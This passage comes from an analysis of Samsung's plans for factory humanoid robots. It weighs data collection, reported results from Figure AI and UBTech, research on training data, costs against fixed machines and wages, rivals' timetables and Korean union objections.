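A smaller site at Gumi could still produce a lot of data. If it had 100 robots, each recording four usable hours a day for 250 days a year, it would collect 100,000 hours a year. That is enough for six million one-minute attempts, or 120,000 for each of 50 jobs. Samsung would need five years to reach LG's half a million hours, or one year if it generated four hours of simulated data for every real one. These inputs are assumptions, and the site could have far more than 100 robots, given that it has a share of 19 trillion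 won.

Hours are also a crude measure of progress. Hwang points out that the first real test of LG's data factory will be how accurately and reliably the trained robots work.

### How well humanoids have worked so far

The most detailed public data comes from Figure AI. In November 2025, the company published results from 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Its Figure 02 robots took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them on a fixture for welding. They ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded over 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars.

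The line required a cycle of 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. Figure's target was to place more than 99% of parts correctly in each shift, with no human interventions. At exactly 99%, the robots would have misplaced 900 of the 90,000 parts, compared with nine at Hauser's 99.99%. Figure also reported that the forearm failed most often, because it had many moving parts and cables in a small space. Samsung's 20-motor hands may have the same problem.

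UBTech, a Chinese company, sells humanoids to car and electronics factories. Its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was 30 to 50% as productive as a person, and only in certain jobs, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. At 40%, a robot would need 20 hours to do what a person does in eight, which helps explain why Samsung wants batteries that let its robots work around the clock.

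Walden's chief executive, Russ Tedrake, said in September that its robots were operating daily in Toyota's factories, but Han's report contains no figures for their speed or errors. The Figure and UBTech numbers are about a year old and come from the makers, and newer robots are probably better. Still, all of these jobs were simpler than assembling a phone, and the published results were well short of what Samsung needs.

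### Does owning many factories help?

Roh argues that Samsung can collect more varied data than other companies because it makes chips, phones and appliances, Financial News reports.

There is good evidence that varied training data helps robots learn. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), Lin, Hu and colleagues trained robots on different mixtures of demonstrations. Adding new places and objects helped much more than adding demonstrations with the same ones. Data that four people collected in one afternoon was enough to reach about 90% success on two tasks in unfamiliar places. But the experiment varied only the places and objects within each task, so it does not establish that learning to pack televisions would make a robot better at fitting phone cameras.

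Evidence for transfer between tasks is more mixed but still encouraging. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, reported in 2025 that its π0.5 model could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. In the first phase of training, about 97% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing household work, including other kinds of robot and material from the web. The model performed worse when the data from other robots was removed. The variety of Samsung's factories could help in the same way. However, tidying a bedroom does not require placing objects to within a tenth of a millimetre, and precise skills may depend more on the exact part and fixture.

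Samsung also has less useful data than its number of factories suggests. A machine that places components on a circuit board records its own movements, which are almost useless for training a robot with five-fingered hands. The useful data comes from jobs people still do, and Samsung has to record those from scratch. Its chip plants are among the most automated factories in the world, so they may contribute less of this data than their size suggests.

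The stronger argument is that Samsung can be its own first customer. Its engineers can stop a line, change a fixture to suit the robot and study every failure, whereas an outside customer might cancel the contract. Samsung could also put 100 robots on the same job. If each made 180 attempts an hour at a 99.99% success rate, together they would fail nearly twice an hour, often enough for engineers to keep finding and fixing rare faults.

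A humanoid also has to compete on cost, both with people and with fixed automation, meaning a machine built for one job. Suppose a fixed machine costs 200 million won, plus 50 million to adapt it for each of four new phone models, for a total of 400 million over five years. It does the job once every three seconds. A humanoid costs 100 million won, lasts five years and takes 15 seconds.

| Jobs needed per hour | Fixed machine | Humanoids |
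|---|---|---|
| 240 | 400 million won | 1 robot, 100 million won |
| 960 | 400 million won | 4 robots, 400 million won |
| 1,200 | 400 million won | 5 robots, 500 million won |

The prices and speeds are invented, and the table leaves out repairs, but the pattern is realistic. Fixed machines are better for large volumes of identical work, and humanoids for small volumes or products that change often. Samsung's plan, which Park reported in July, is to start with lines that have little automation, and this looks right. But many jobs on those lines are still manual because they are hard to automate. For example, many fixed machines have also failed at plugging in a floppy cable.

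A humanoid is less likely to pay for itself in countries where wages are lower than in South Korea. At 6,000 hours a year for five years, the same 100-million-won humanoid costs about 3,300 won an hour. If it works at 40% of human speed, matching one person takes two and a half robots, which cost about 8,300 won an hour. South Korea's minimum wage in 2026 is 10,320 won an hour, which leaves about 2,000 won for electricity, repairs and supervision. Samsung's own employees earn well above the minimum, so the robot might pay for itself at Gumi. But Samsung makes most of its phones in Vietnam and India, where labour is much cheaper, and its 2030 plan covers those plants too.

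Samsung's factories give it an advantage in testing and improving a robot, but their advantage for training one is less certain. They are also less unusual than Roh's argument suggests, because Hyundai, LG and Tesla all have large factories where they can use their own humanoids.

### Rivals' timetables

| Company | Near-term step | Later plan |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, DX Division | Trials in manufacturing and logistics, 2027 | AI-driven factories by 2030, with no number of humanoids |
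| Samsung, DS Division | Evaluation of outside companies' robots, 2027 | Robots in chip plants from 2028 |
| Hyundai Motor Group | Training Atlas for factory work | Sorting parts from 2028, assembly from 2030 |
| LG Electronics | Two-legged model in early 2027 | Home humanoids around 2030, after industrial robots |
| UBTech | Capacity for 5,000 industrial humanoids a year in 2026 | 10,000 a year in 2027 |
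| Tesla | Start of Optimus production by the end of 2026 | Public sales by the end of 2027 |

Samsung plans to test in 2027 whether its robot can do useful work, while Hyundai plans to give Atlas a regular job in 2028. That job is parts sequencing, which means arranging components in the order the cars on the line will need them. It requires strength and accurate recognition of parts but not much finger dexterity. Hyundai said in January 2026 that Atlas would start at its plant in the US state of Georgia and move to assembly by 2030, once it had proved safe and reliable.

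If Samsung starts with precise assembly, it will attempt in its first trials what Hyundai has put off for several years. Newsway's report also mentions logistics, which suggests that Samsung may also begin with carrying and sorting.

Like Samsung, LG plans to use its robots in industry first and in homes later, but it has given an approximate date for homes, which Samsung has not. LG is also considering selling its robot data to other companies, though its own robots have priority for now.

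UBTech's figures, from late 2025, are for production capacity, and a company that can make 10,000 robots may sell fewer. Elon Musk gave Tesla's dates in January 2026. He had earlier predicted that more than 1,000 Optimus robots would be working at Tesla in 2025, which did not happen, so there is some reason to doubt the new dates. Still, Chinese companies were already delivering humanoids to factories in 2025, at least a year before Samsung's first planned trial.

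### Jobs and unions

The clearest objection from Korean workers has come from the Hyundai Motor union. In January 2026, shortly after the company presented its plans for Atlas at CES, the union warned that not a single robot could enter the workplace without an agreement between labour and management. It expected humanoids to cause an employment shock. President Lee Jae-myung responded later that month that society could not avoid the technology and would have to adapt to it.

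It is unclear whether any Samsung union has taken a position on humanoids. On 1 July the Samsung Electronics branch of a union based mainly in the chip business asked for three-way talks with the company and the government about the national "mega project", ETNews reported. This government investment programme includes expanding robot production. The union emphasised chips and keeping skilled people, and said it hoped for constructive dialogue.

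Samsung's plans give workers reasons to ask about robots. SDS said it would replace lines that rely heavily on manual labour, and ETNews reported that the chip division aims to minimise its remaining manual work. In its March announcement, Samsung promised safer workplaces and higher productivity but made no commitment on jobs. The DX Division also has a strong motive to cut costs because it lost 800 billion won in the second quarter of 2026, according to inews24.

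Korean unions have had more legal room to object since March 2026, when a change to labour law widened the definition of a labour dispute to include some management decisions that affect working conditions. A small trial at Gumi might not qualify as grounds for a dispute, but a plan to replace a whole manual line probably would, and Samsung would then have to persuade its workers to accept it.
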